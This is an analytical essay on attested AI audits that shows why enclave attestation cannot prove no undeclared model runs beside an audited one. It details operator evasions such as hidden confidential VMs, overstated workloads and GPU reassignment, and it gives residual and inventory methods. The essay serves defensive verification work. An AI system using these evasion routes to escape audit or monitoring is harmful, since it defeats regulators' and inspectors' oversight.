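# Completeness in verifiable AI audits: confirming that no unmonitored model or enclave runs beside the audited one

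## What an attested audit proves, and how a second model can escape it

A verifiable AI audit examines an AI system and produces a result that outsiders can check without trusting the company that runs the system. The operator runs the hardware and makes claims about its use, and an outside auditor checks those claims. The operator wants to keep the model's weights secret from the auditor. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they are the most valuable thing many AI companies own. The auditor wants to keep the test questions secret from the operator, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer. Several research groups, and more recently Google, have tried to solve this problem by running the audit inside protected hardware, which keeps both the weights and the questions secret and produces a signed record of what it ran.

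Auditors often want to know about more than one test. A regulator, or another country under a treaty, may care what an operator's machines did over a whole month. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this with nuclear inspection, where states declare their facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI operator would likewise declare which models and jobs ran, on which hardware and when. The auditor then has to establish that the declaration is accurate (each declared job ran as stated), that the jobs kept to the agreed policy, and that the declaration is complete (it leaves out no relevant activity, or no more than a stated amount). Protected hardware gives good evidence of accuracy but, because of how it works, almost none of completeness.

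### How protected hardware vouches for a program

On most data-centre servers, host software called the hypervisor divides the processors, memory and attached devices among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine it manages. When an audit takes place on the operator's own servers, the operator has that control.

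A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, removes this power. It is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read and whose starting code outsiders can verify. Older designs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The processor encrypts everything the CVM keeps in memory. It creates a new key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). The hypervisor still allocates memory, disk and devices, but it can read only ciphertext. Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and Nvidia's H100 has its own protected mode with an encrypted link to the CVM.

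The auditor also needs to know what is inside the sealed area. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and settings that go into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on proving properties of large generative models, describes this process for Intel TDX. The hypervisor, which is untrusted in this design, requests a new CVM, and Intel's TDX module measures the CVM's components during its creation. Later, software inside the CVM can ask the module for a report on those measurements, and a special-purpose enclave signs the report so that people elsewhere can check it.

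The signed report is an attestation. Its signature traces back to a secret in the chip, for which the manufacturer publishes a certificate, so the scheme assumes that the manufacturer has kept its own keys safe. With each request the auditor sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the report must contain. Without it, an operator could answer today's request with a report from last month, when the machine was still running the approved software. The auditor checks the certificates and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the value that the approved software should produce. An independent party must also be able to rebuild that software from public source and get the same hash. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues point out, an outsider learns that the enclave runs some fixed software without learning which.

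A genuine measurement can still mislead if it omits something that affects how the program behaves. Trask and colleagues describe an enclave with a remote-login server left on, which would let an administrator log in and change the code after the hash has been sent out. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, which heavily emphasized such gaps, and adds that the hash should include feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments if they matter to the result. Measurement coverage is the degree to which the hash includes everything that affects the program's behavior. It concerns only what is inside a single TEE, so even perfect coverage would not help establish completeness, which concerns everything outside that TEE.

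The documentation from Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, lists three things that customers can check with a combined report from the processor and GPU: whether the hardware is genuine, whether its configuration is secure (debugging off, protected mode on), and whether the expected code is loaded. A customer who wants to keep prompts private needs little more, but the list does not cover what else the machine is doing.

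### One attested audit from start to finish

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, presents a protocol that covers a model's preparation, audit and everyday use.

The preparation step is optional. A TEE starts from a known image, generates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and attests to both the image and the public key. The model's owner checks that attestation, encrypts the model so that only this TEE can open it, and sends it in. The TEE then quantizes the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. It hashes both versions, creates an attestation linking the two hashes, and publishes it in a transparency log, a public register of such records. Anyone who sees an audit of the smaller model can then trace that model back to the original.

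For the audit, a new TEE starts in the same way. The owner sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and test data. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops malicious code in either party's package from interfering with the TEE's own logic or with measurements already taken. The TEE then produces one aggregate result and publishes an attestation that binds it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

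When the model goes into use, another TEE downloads the earlier attestations, receives the model from its owner and compares hashes. The TEE aborts if the model differs from the audited one. Otherwise, a user can send an encrypted prompt and get back an answer with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer could take that attestation to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

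Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, which they quantized to four bits. They ran 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarisation and toxicity. On general knowledge, the quantized model in the enclave scored 51.4 per cent, against 58.9 per cent for the unquantized model on an ordinary GPU. The gap comes mostly from the lower precision and a shorter context.

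The prototype was expensive to run because it had to do all its computation on the CPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The factor of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares a plain CPU with a GPU, before the enclave roughly doubles the bill. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production version on GPUs with a protected mode could reduce the overhead to about five times. Trask and colleagues, relying on a figure from Nvidia, put the computing overhead of their own GPU enclave below 5 per cent. The prototype's cost is therefore a rather poor guide to what an attested audit needs to cost now.

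The protocol has six security goals: verifiable models, verifiable audits, confidentiality, transparency, no traces left between sessions, and verifiable outputs. It assumes an adversary who can tamper with the network, take snapshots of memory and control the host. But the goals don't cover the rest of the machine, so an adversary who leaves the audited TEE alone can start another model or enclave there without violating any of them.

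### Several parties, and a proprietary model

Designers of attested audits have tended to write a new protocol, and establish trust from scratch, for each arrangement of parties and secrets. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, offers reusable parts instead. It combines attested computations into workflows with several stages and several parties that don't trust one another. The Cambridge protocol already contains a small chain of this kind, since the attestations from the preparation step and the audit both include the hash of the quantized model, which lets a reader link them.

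*Cove* describes three applications built from its components: inference with attested evidence of a model's capabilities, confidential benchmarks, and mutual verification of capabilities between two parties. The working demonstration covers the confidential benchmark and runs on Intel TDX through dstack, a platform that puts ordinary software containers into CVMs. Dstack's developers promise users that they can verify exactly what is running, and that promise holds for the container a user connects to. Chaining attestations extends the evidence to more jobs and parties, but a job that was never added to the chain leaves no detectable break in it.

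*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting outside evaluators study a model's internal computations, where suppressed abilities might show up, through a standard interface that never reveals the weights. It rates the underlying confidential computing as ready for production, but the evaluation layer is a design that has yet to be built and tested. Even if it works as intended, evaluators who study one model this way would learn nothing new about other models running beside it.

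The most substantial real case so far is a pilot that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says its purpose is to hide the model's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's prompts from Google. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used the same software on public material, the old GPT-2 and a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. In the 2026 pilot, both sides used assets they wanted to protect.

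Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the software that runs it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, supplied prompts from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark, which no model had ever processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then judged. Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated the same model with its own private prompts on harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined, another non-profit, provided PySyft, the software the parties use to submit and approve code. All of it ran on Google's cloud, in a CVM with Intel TDX and a single H100.

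In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, each party first asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software. The parties then upload their material and review each other's code, and the enclave runs only what both have approved. Either party may black out secret parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The enclave shuts down after the evaluation.

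Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of that. AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against the agreed list, because Gemini's software includes proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to remove. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. Outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system bit for bit, because the build takes private signing keys as an input. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report, so the operator handles the evidence about itself.

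All of those gaps concern the one enclave that held the test, and better engineering could close them. The pilot's evidence has another limit that engineering inside the enclave would not fix. Trask and colleagues make no claim about other workloads on the host, and their procedure does not compare the tested weights with those behind Google's public service. I would not count either omission against the pilot's secrecy, since a second model on the same server could not have read AVERI's prompts. But both matter a great deal to anyone who uses such a report as evidence of what an operator's machines were doing.

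### Why more attestations do not add up to completeness

An attestation supports the claim that a particular instance ran particular code on particular weights, but an auditor checking a declaration wants to establish that every instance on the host was declared.

Let D be the set of instances that the operator declared for a host over some period, and R the set of instances that actually ran there. A valid attestation for each declared instance shows that D is contained in R, so every declared instance ran. Completeness is the reverse, that R is contained in D, meaning that no undeclared instance ran. Ten valid attestations show that at least ten instances ran, but the auditor needs to know the maximum number that ran, and further attestations can only raise the minimum.

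Gloria Z argues that attestations of approved code from every chip in the building would not rule out a second model, because each attestation describes a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and not the chip as a whole. The machine's hypervisor could start a second CVM with a different model, or with the same model and no monitoring, and neither CVM has access to information about the other. Every GPU could then appear to be filled with compliant work even though a small share of the computing, one per cent in Gloria Z's example, goes elsewhere.

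An operator can hide a second model without breaking encryption or forging a signature. Suppose the hypervisor has created the audited CVM and the auditor has verified its report. The hypervisor then requests another CVM from the hardware and loads an undeclared model into it. The hardware measures this CVM just as faithfully. But in the sequence that *PAL*M* describes, a report is created when software inside a CVM requests it, and the operator has no reason to make the undeclared software do so. Nobody outside therefore receives the measurement of the hidden workload.

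Starting another virtual machine on the same host also changes nothing in the audited CVM. The audited CVM's measurement covers only its own contents, so it stays the same whatever else the hypervisor starts. This is deliberate, because outsiders couldn't compare the measurement with a published value if it changed with every neighbour. The audited CVM also cannot check for a neighbour itself, because the processor encrypts the neighbour's memory and the hypervisor decides which processors, memory and devices are visible to each virtual machine.

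The isolation that hides the second model also protects the audit. If the audited CVM could read its neighbours' memory, the neighbours could presumably read the weights and test questions in the audited CVM, and no operator or auditor would agree to use it. A human inspector with full administrative access to the host could find an undeclared model in an ordinary virtual machine by reading its memory, but would find ciphertext if the model ran in a CVM.

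Hardware could in principle keep the contents of every CVM secret and still sign a statement of how many CVMs it is hosting. However, the TDX report in *PAL*M* covers the CVM's image, the TDX module's image and any data the CVM adds, but doesn't count other CVMs. The hypervisor keeps that count, and the operator controls the hypervisor.

The second model also need not run at the same time as the audited one. A nonce proves only that a report was fresh when the auditor requested it. The operator might later shut down the audited CVM and assign its GPU to another CVM, and the earlier report would not reveal the change.

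### Two kinds of commitment and two kinds of evasion

Rinberg's *Auditor in a box: tools for third party auditing* distinguishes positive commitments from negative ones. The post describes an open-weight language model that runs inside a TEE and answers agreed questions about a company's private data, such as whether the company used certain personal data in training. The answer gives a positive commitment that a specific check ran on specific data and had a specific outcome. By default, it gives no negative commitment, which is an assurance that the company is not doing the same thing somewhere the auditor does not monitor. To get one, Rinberg proposes giving the auditor access to the whole system, with periodic return visits, so the negative commitment depends on a person's inspection and not on the TEE.

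Attested audits place some limits on what an operator can do after the test, though this is easy to miss if one confuses two ways of evading an audit.

An operator might pass the audit with one model and serve customers another. Attestation is good at catching this if it continues after the test. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the TEE that serves customers refuses to load a model whose hash differs from the audited one, and customers can check the evidence with every answer. This defence depends on customers, or software acting for them, checking that evidence, because an operator who controls the routing could send those who don't check to an unprotected server. The double-blind pilot had no such step after the test, so its evidence does not rule out substitution, though a later version could add one.

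The operator might instead run a second model beside the audited one. Every customer who checks an attestation still gets a correct one, because they are all talking to the audited model. The second model might serve a few favoured users, support the operator's own research, or still be in training and serve nobody. Every hash matches, the customers have nothing to complain about, and the people who use the second model have no reason to report it.

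An auditor can catch a substitution by comparing two known models, the one that passed the audit and the one that answers. To catch an additional model, the auditor has to account for the whole machine, including the parts the operator hasn't declared. Gloria Z places this problem in the hardest group of open problems in TEE-based verification, those with no settled design. In that assessment, it is difficult to put a tight upper bound on undeclared computing even in a known data centre.

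## State the claim: how much unaccounted activity would matter

Practically every server runs something besides the declared model. Even on an honest operator's machine, the hypervisor, GPU drivers and fault-monitoring software run alongside it, and an engineer may try out a small model for ten minutes. An auditor therefore can't certify that nothing else is running, and can only hope to certify an upper limit on what else is. Gloria Z defines completeness this way, as an upper bound on the computing resources that the declarations leave unaccounted for.

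Such a bound needs a scope (which machines it covers), a period, a threshold and an assumed adversary (what a cheating operator could do). The threshold should come with a probability of detection and a deadline. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI treaties can learn from arms control, Daley (2026) asks how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly. The deadline matters because inspectors get no warning if they detect the run only after the operator has trained and copied the model.

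Engineers can work out what a given check would detect, but how much undetected activity to tolerate is a political decision. Daley's example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from the seismologists. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

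Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every conceivable evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified. Setting the threshold before seeing the evidence gives an auditor some protection against that argument. It also removes the temptation to choose whatever threshold the evidence meets.

### Where a second model fits among the things to verify

Declarations can fail in accuracy, in policy adherence or in completeness. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the same problem into four subgoals. Their study is a RAND working paper without formal peer review, and its framework adapts one that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. The auditor has to verify that:

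- declared uses of computing happened as declared (1.A, accuracy);
- those uses have the properties that the rules require (1.B, policy adherence);
- the declared computing clusters had no large undeclared uses (2.A);
- no large undeclared clusters exist (2.B).

A second model in a second CVM on a declared server falls under 2.A, while an unlisted rack of GPUs falls under 2.B, even if it is in a building the auditor knows about. Gloria Z's definition of completeness covers both, but auditors need different evidence for each, and finding hidden sites depends largely on tracking chips.

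A cheating operator needs only one of these checks to fail, and will presumably target the one where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest subgoal. By that standard, a flawless attested audit is worth little to a treaty inspector if nobody has checked subgoal 2.A.

The operator could also cheat in two places, staying just under the threshold both on known machines and at a hidden site. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the overall threshold.

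### Calculating the residual

The residual is the largest amount of undeclared activity that the evidence still allows. For a fixed set of machines it is a subtraction:

residual = capacity available over the period − capacity verifiably used

A server with eight GPUs has 5,760 GPU-hours available over 30 days. If the auditor can verify declared jobs that needed 5,500 of them, the residual is 260 GPU-hours, or 4.5 per cent. The GPUs may well have been idle for all of that time, but the auditor has to count those hours as unaccounted for until evidence shows that they were idle. An honest operator who uses only half of a server's capacity therefore starts with a large residual.

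The word "verifiably" matters because an operator can hide a gap by overstating the declared work. Suppose the jobs declared at 5,500 GPU-hours really took 4,950, because the operator's code runs faster than the operator admits. The auditor still calculates a residual of 260 hours, but the operator has 810 available for other work. Every job on the list is real, and the GPUs look almost full. The inaccurate declaration also makes the completeness estimate wrong. Gloria Z suggests re-running a random selection of declared jobs to catch such overstatements.

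To avoid relying on the operator's own timings, an auditor can count the arithmetic operations in the declared jobs and ask how little hardware time they could have taken. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues set out uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The auditor deliberately assumes a high value, because if the assumed value were low, an operator with faster code could finish early and use the spare time unseen. As a result, some honestly used chip-hours go unaccounted for when the operator's code is slower than assumed.

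The residual depends heavily on the assumed best achievable utilisation. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the code, and note that training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent. If a cluster's declared operations come to 40 per cent of its theoretical peak for the month, and the best achievable utilisation is 50 per cent, those jobs account for 80 per cent of the chip-hours and leave a residual of 20 per cent. If the best achievable is 45 per cent, the residual is 11 per cent. To reduce the residual to 1 per cent by this method alone, the auditor would have to show that nobody could run those jobs at more than 40.4 per cent utilisation.

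I doubt anyone can predict the best possible speed of a large AI job so precisely. Baker and colleagues expect significant error bars to remain and suggest the auditor might help an honest operator reach the assumed efficiency, possibly with compensation. They also describe physical measurements that could narrow the range.

### One per cent of a data centre

In Gloria Z's example, a hidden job diverts 1 per cent of the computing power of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 10^19. At 10^17 operations a second, the job takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days (Gloria Z rounds it to 100), to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This assumes that the diverted GPUs run at full speed. At 50 per cent utilisation, the job would take about 231 days.

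A bound of 1 per cent allows more undeclared computation the longer the audit period is. Over 30 days, 1 per cent of this data centre's computation is about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. An auditor checking each month separately could pass four in a row while the operator completed the forbidden run. The auditor therefore has to add up the residuals over as long as a hidden run might last. Keeping a year's undeclared work below 10^24 operations would require a bound of about 0.32 per cent.

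The number of chips also matters for scope. One per cent of 10,000 GPUs is 100, but Baker and colleagues limit their study to "large-scale" activity, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The hidden run in Gloria Z's example falls well below that definition, even though it would break the proposed treaty. A scheme could therefore meet the standard in one document but not the other.

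Any threshold expressed in operations may also stop excluding dangerous training over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation when it answers, without a new training run.

### One per cent of a single server

A hidden model that only answers queries needs far fewer resources than one in training. The example host for the rest of the audit is a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Nvidia says each GPU has 141 GB of memory, can read it at 4.8 terabytes a second, and supports confidential computing. The declared model and its working memory take up 900 GB of the host's 1,128 GB of GPU memory, which leaves 228 GB.

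A second model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 100 GB. It fits in the free memory and leaves 128 GB for its working data.

To produce a token, an ordinary dense model has to read all its weights from memory once. The eight GPUs together can read 38.4 terabytes a second. One per cent of that is 384 GB a second, enough to read a 100 GB model 3.84 times. The hidden model can therefore produce nearly four tokens a second, or about 330,000 a day, which is roughly 250,000 English words. It could also produce that many by running at full speed for about 14 minutes a day.

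That figure assumes the hidden model handles one conversation at a time. If it handled 32 together, each pass would produce one token for each conversation, and the daily output could approach ten million tokens. Reading each conversation's working memory would take some extra bandwidth.

The share of the host that this single stream uses depends heavily on what the auditor measures. A pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The table uses Gloria Z's round figure of 10^15 operations per second for each GPU.

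| Resource | Whole host | Hidden model, single stream | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 1,128 GB | 100 GB | 8.9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 38.4 TB/s | 0.384 TB/s | 1% |
| Operations | 8 × 10^15 per second | 7.7 × 10^11 per second | about 0.01% |

If the auditor proved that undeclared work used at most 1 per cent of the host's operations, the bound would be about a hundred times too loose to exclude this model. But the same bound would be very strict for training, because a hidden job using 1 per cent of the host's operations would need almost 400 years to reach 10^24 operations. A bound that rules out hidden training can therefore be far too loose to rule out a hidden model that answers queries.

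Memory looks like the best place to search, because the hidden model takes up nearly a tenth of it. However, the operator can move the weights out of GPU memory when the model is not in use, so a single check at a time the operator expects might find nothing.

For a model that answers queries, an auditor can set the threshold by starting from the smallest hidden use that would matter. If 10,000 hidden tokens a day would be a serious breach, the auditor has to bound unaccounted memory bandwidth at about 0.03 per cent, or 26 seconds a day at full speed. Baker and colleagues accept that uses this small could go undetected within the error of power meters and similar sensors. They focus on large-scale computing partly because checks on smaller uses would be more intrusive, but they acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at small scale.

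### How accountants and nuclear inspectors look for omissions

Financial auditors have the same difficulty with a company's books. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets US standards for auditing listed companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, separates the claim that recorded transactions occurred from the claim of completeness, which is that the accounts include every transaction they should. Under the standard, a test's relevance depends on whether the auditor designed it to find overstatement or understatement.

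An auditor checks whether a recorded sale is real by picking it from the ledger and looking for outside evidence of it. That procedure can't find a sale or debt that the company never recorded. Fieldguide, an audit software company, explains that auditors test for completeness in the opposite direction, starting with a record outside the ledger, such as a supplier's statement, and checking whether the ledger has a matching entry.

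The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, on sampling, warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a misstatement. Similarly, an AI auditor who re-ran every declared job could still miss an undeclared one. The auditor therefore needs to start with evidence that exists whether or not the operator declares a job, such as an electricity reading or a record of network traffic, and look for the declaration that explains it.

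The PCAOB's rules on the reliability of evidence also apply well to AI audits. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor who relies on data the company produced must test whether the data are complete or test the controls over their completeness. Data from an operator's own job scheduler would need such testing. Asking staff is not enough by itself. Observing a process shows only what happened during the observation, and people may behave differently when watched.

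Nuclear inspectors learned about completeness from Iraq. Before 1991 they concentrated on the material that states had declared. Iraq had reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, but it also had a weapons programme at its Tuwaitha research centre. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* recounts that Iraq concealed this programme from the agency's inspectors. The IAEA's account of the inspections after the 1991 war describes years of press speculation about secret activities but no hard information. What little else the inspectors had came from national sources, in edited form.

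The existing safeguards were much better suited to protecting declared material than to finding undeclared activity. Iraq later disclosed a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel, and an IAEA document describes that plan as "a blatant and readily detectable violation". Attestation, too, is much better at protecting what the operator has declared.

In 1991 the IAEA and its member states began to study how safeguards could better detect undeclared material and activities. The Additional Protocol of 1997 expanded the information and access that participating states must give inspectors.

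The agency words its conclusions according to the evidence it has. In its statement for 2006, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, it concluded only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" for 78 states that had comprehensive safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. It reached the same conclusion about Iran's declared material, while reporting that it could not resolve questions about whether Iran's declarations were complete.

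With the protocol in force, inspectors can reach a "broader conclusion" about all nuclear material in a state, including that they found no indication of undeclared material or activities. They had done so for 72 countries at the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty). AI auditors could make the same distinction between declared and undeclared activity, and report on declared jobs without implying anything about undeclared ones.

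The comparison has limits. Gloria Z expects AI to be considerably harder to verify, because a dangerous model may not need rare, detectable materials and anyone with the weights can copy them or send them abroad.

### A careless operator, a dishonest company and a state

Evidence that tightly bounds one operator's unaccounted activity can put almost no bound on another's. A careless operator forgets to declare a test job or loses track of an old server. It has no reason to alter its logs or time its activity to avoid inspection, so ordinary records and a few spot checks have a good chance of finding the omission.

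Gloria Z describes the usual adversary in confidential computing as an operator who wants to cut corners for commercial gain. This operator controls the hypervisor and the job scheduler, and can overstate declared work or put an unmonitored second model wherever the checks are weakest. Because a dishonest company hides activity on purpose, if a meter could be wrong by 2 per cent, the auditor has to assume the company is using all of that 2 per cent. But the company probably cannot forge the chip's signature, and its employees might report it.

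A state may have much greater powers. In Gloria Z's treaty scenario, it can have physical access to the data centre before inspectors arrive, influence over the companies that make the chips, and a large intelligence service. Anyone able to certify a chip's signing key could, in principle, produce valid attestations for any software without possessing the chip. An auditor who can't rule that out can't rely on the figure for verified use, so the residual could be the entire machine. Gloria Z also points out that companies have little commercial incentive to defend their products against such an adversary.

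In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions for dealings between states. One is that developers will be able to train a large model across several sites with little loss of efficiency, so rules would also have to cover small data centres. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that a few years of serious effort might make it possible.

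For the example host, an auditor guarding against a dishonest company might write: "From 1 to 30 September, undeclared jobs used no more than 0.03 per cent of the memory bandwidth of this server's eight GPUs on any day. We hold this with 90 per cent confidence, assuming that the operator controls all the software but has not altered the chips." Before testing the claim, the auditor has to confirm that the server has only eight GPUs.

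## List every processor: attested hardware inventories

An auditor who overlooks a GPU underestimates the machine's capacity and therefore the residual. If the example host had a ninth H200 in a spare slot, the auditor's figures would leave out 720 GPU-hours a month, even if every declared job passed every check. The omission would be nearly three times the 260-hour residual calculated earlier for eight GPUs.

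The list has to cover more than GPUs, because a model can run on anything that does arithmetic and be stored on anything that holds data. The Cambridge prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors alone, though slowly. The example host matches a standard product, the DGX H200. Nvidia's *Core Components* lists two Intel processors with 112 cores in total and 2 TB of system memory, enough for about twenty copies of the 100 GB hidden model. For the closely related DGX H100, Nvidia lists eight data drives of 3.84 TB each, and the hidden model's weights would fill about 0.3 per cent of that space. One version of that server also has BlueField-3 network cards, which contain their own processors and memory.

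### How a GPU identifies itself

The H100 and H200 are GPUs from Nvidia's Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of their protected mode, describes how one of these GPUs establishes its identity.

During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique secret key, the device identity key, into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from the fused key and measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's reports.

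A verifier inside the CVM collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from its driver. The last is Nvidia's root certificate, on which all the others depend. Because someone might have tampered with the driver, the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It then checks the signatures and uses an Nvidia service to check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.

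*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that joins processor and GPU enclaves, explains that the CVM also sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of approved values for the driver and firmware version in use, compares the hashes with it, and fails the GPU if any hash doesn't match.

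The identity certificate is the most useful part of a GPU's attestation for an inventory. Every GPU has a different one, so eight fresh, valid reports with eight different identities show that the operator has at least eight genuine GPUs, provided that nobody has copied or forged a key.

### How a CVM combines the reports

A GPU's report does not show which machine is using the GPU or what software is sending it work. Intel explains that the GPU's enclave relies on the processor's enclave to establish trust in it and to manage the data passing between them. The auditor therefore needs evidence from both enclaves.

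An Intel key for the platform certifies the key that signs the processor's TDX report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the remote party checks this signed report together with the GPU's, and how the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence passes. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, designed its system to run a small program first when the CVM starts. According to Gloria Z, this program fetches the reports of attached devices and adds the results to the report that the processor signs.

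On servers with several GPUs, completeness depends heavily on the mode. Nvidia's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* supports only two. In ordinary confidential-computing mode, the operator can assign each GPU to its own CVM. In "protected PCIe" mode, the operator must assign all the GPUs to a single CVM, because data travels between them unencrypted.

The declared model on the example host takes up 900 GB, so it needs at least seven of the eight GPUs, and protected PCIe mode is the natural choice. In this mode, Nvidia's verifier counts the GPUs and the NVSwitches (the chips that carry data between GPUs), checks each device, and then checks that they are connected as expected. If these checks pass, all eight GPUs are inside the audited CVM. A second CVM on the same host could then not use any of those GPUs or their 228 GB of free memory.

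This is a gain for the auditor that attestation of one CVM alone does not provide. But the operator could still reassign the GPUs after the check, or run a hidden model on the Intel processors in the meantime. The audited CVM could also run a second model if its approved software allowed that. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs in hardware, so Hopper's reason for giving all the GPUs to one CVM no longer applies.

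### What the other parts can sign

Network cards and management chips can also produce signed reports, and two standards bodies have tried to standardize the process. DMTF publishes the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a common set of messages for requesting a component's certificates and signed measurements. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) publishes DICE, a scheme for deriving keys in layers from a device's secret and hashes of its firmware, much as the GPU does.

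Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards among the devices that support SPDM. For the ConnectX-7, Nvidia publishes reference values for the first code the card loads and for the next boot stage, but not for the hash of the fuses and hard-wired settings that fix the chip's security configuration. An auditor could record that hash on the first visit and check later that it hasn't changed, but would have to trust the original value. The BlueField-3's certificates contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. Because the card has general-purpose processors, the auditor also needs to know what operating system and applications they load.

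A server usually also has a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when its main processors are off. In the switch units of Nvidia's GB200 systems, the controller's firmware, the processor's start-up firmware and the switch firmware each have their own signed measurements. An auditor can supply the nonce for each request, and should always do so, because the management controller generates one if the command-line user omits it.

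These reports cover only the parts that respond, but the auditor can use TCG's platform certificate to find out which parts should respond. The server's manufacturer signs a list of the components it installed, with their models and serial numbers, and links the list to a key in the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records how the machine started. If the certificate lists eight GPUs and only seven send reports, the auditor knows to ask about the eighth. However, the list describes the machine as the manufacturer assembled it. TCG provides for signed updates when parts change, but an operator who secretly adds a card has no reason to request one.

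### The inventory for the example host

The table uses Nvidia's parts lists for the DGX H200 and H100, and an Nvidia datasheet for the version with two BlueField-3 cards. Other servers with eight H200s may differ, so the auditor should start from the manufacturer's list for the exact model.

| Component | Could it run or store a model? | What rests on cryptography | What rests on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
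| 2 Intel processors | Runs one slowly | Signed TDX report from a CVM | Number of processors fitted |
| 2 TB system memory | Stores one | No separate identity for each module | Number and size of modules |
| 8 H200 GPUs | Runs and stores one | Identity, firmware and mode of each GPU | Absence of further GPUs |
| 4 NVSwitches | No, but they connect GPUs | Firmware, configuration and connections | Absence of other links |
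| 8 ConnectX-7 cards | No, but they connect to other machines | Identity and firmware | Cables, and absence of further cards |
| 2 BlueField-3 cards | Possibly a small one | Identity and firmware | Storage, cables and extra ports |
| Main management controller, plus one on each BlueField-3 | Unlikely, but they can control other parts | Firmware, if the manufacturer supports signed reports | Identity otherwise, and network connections |
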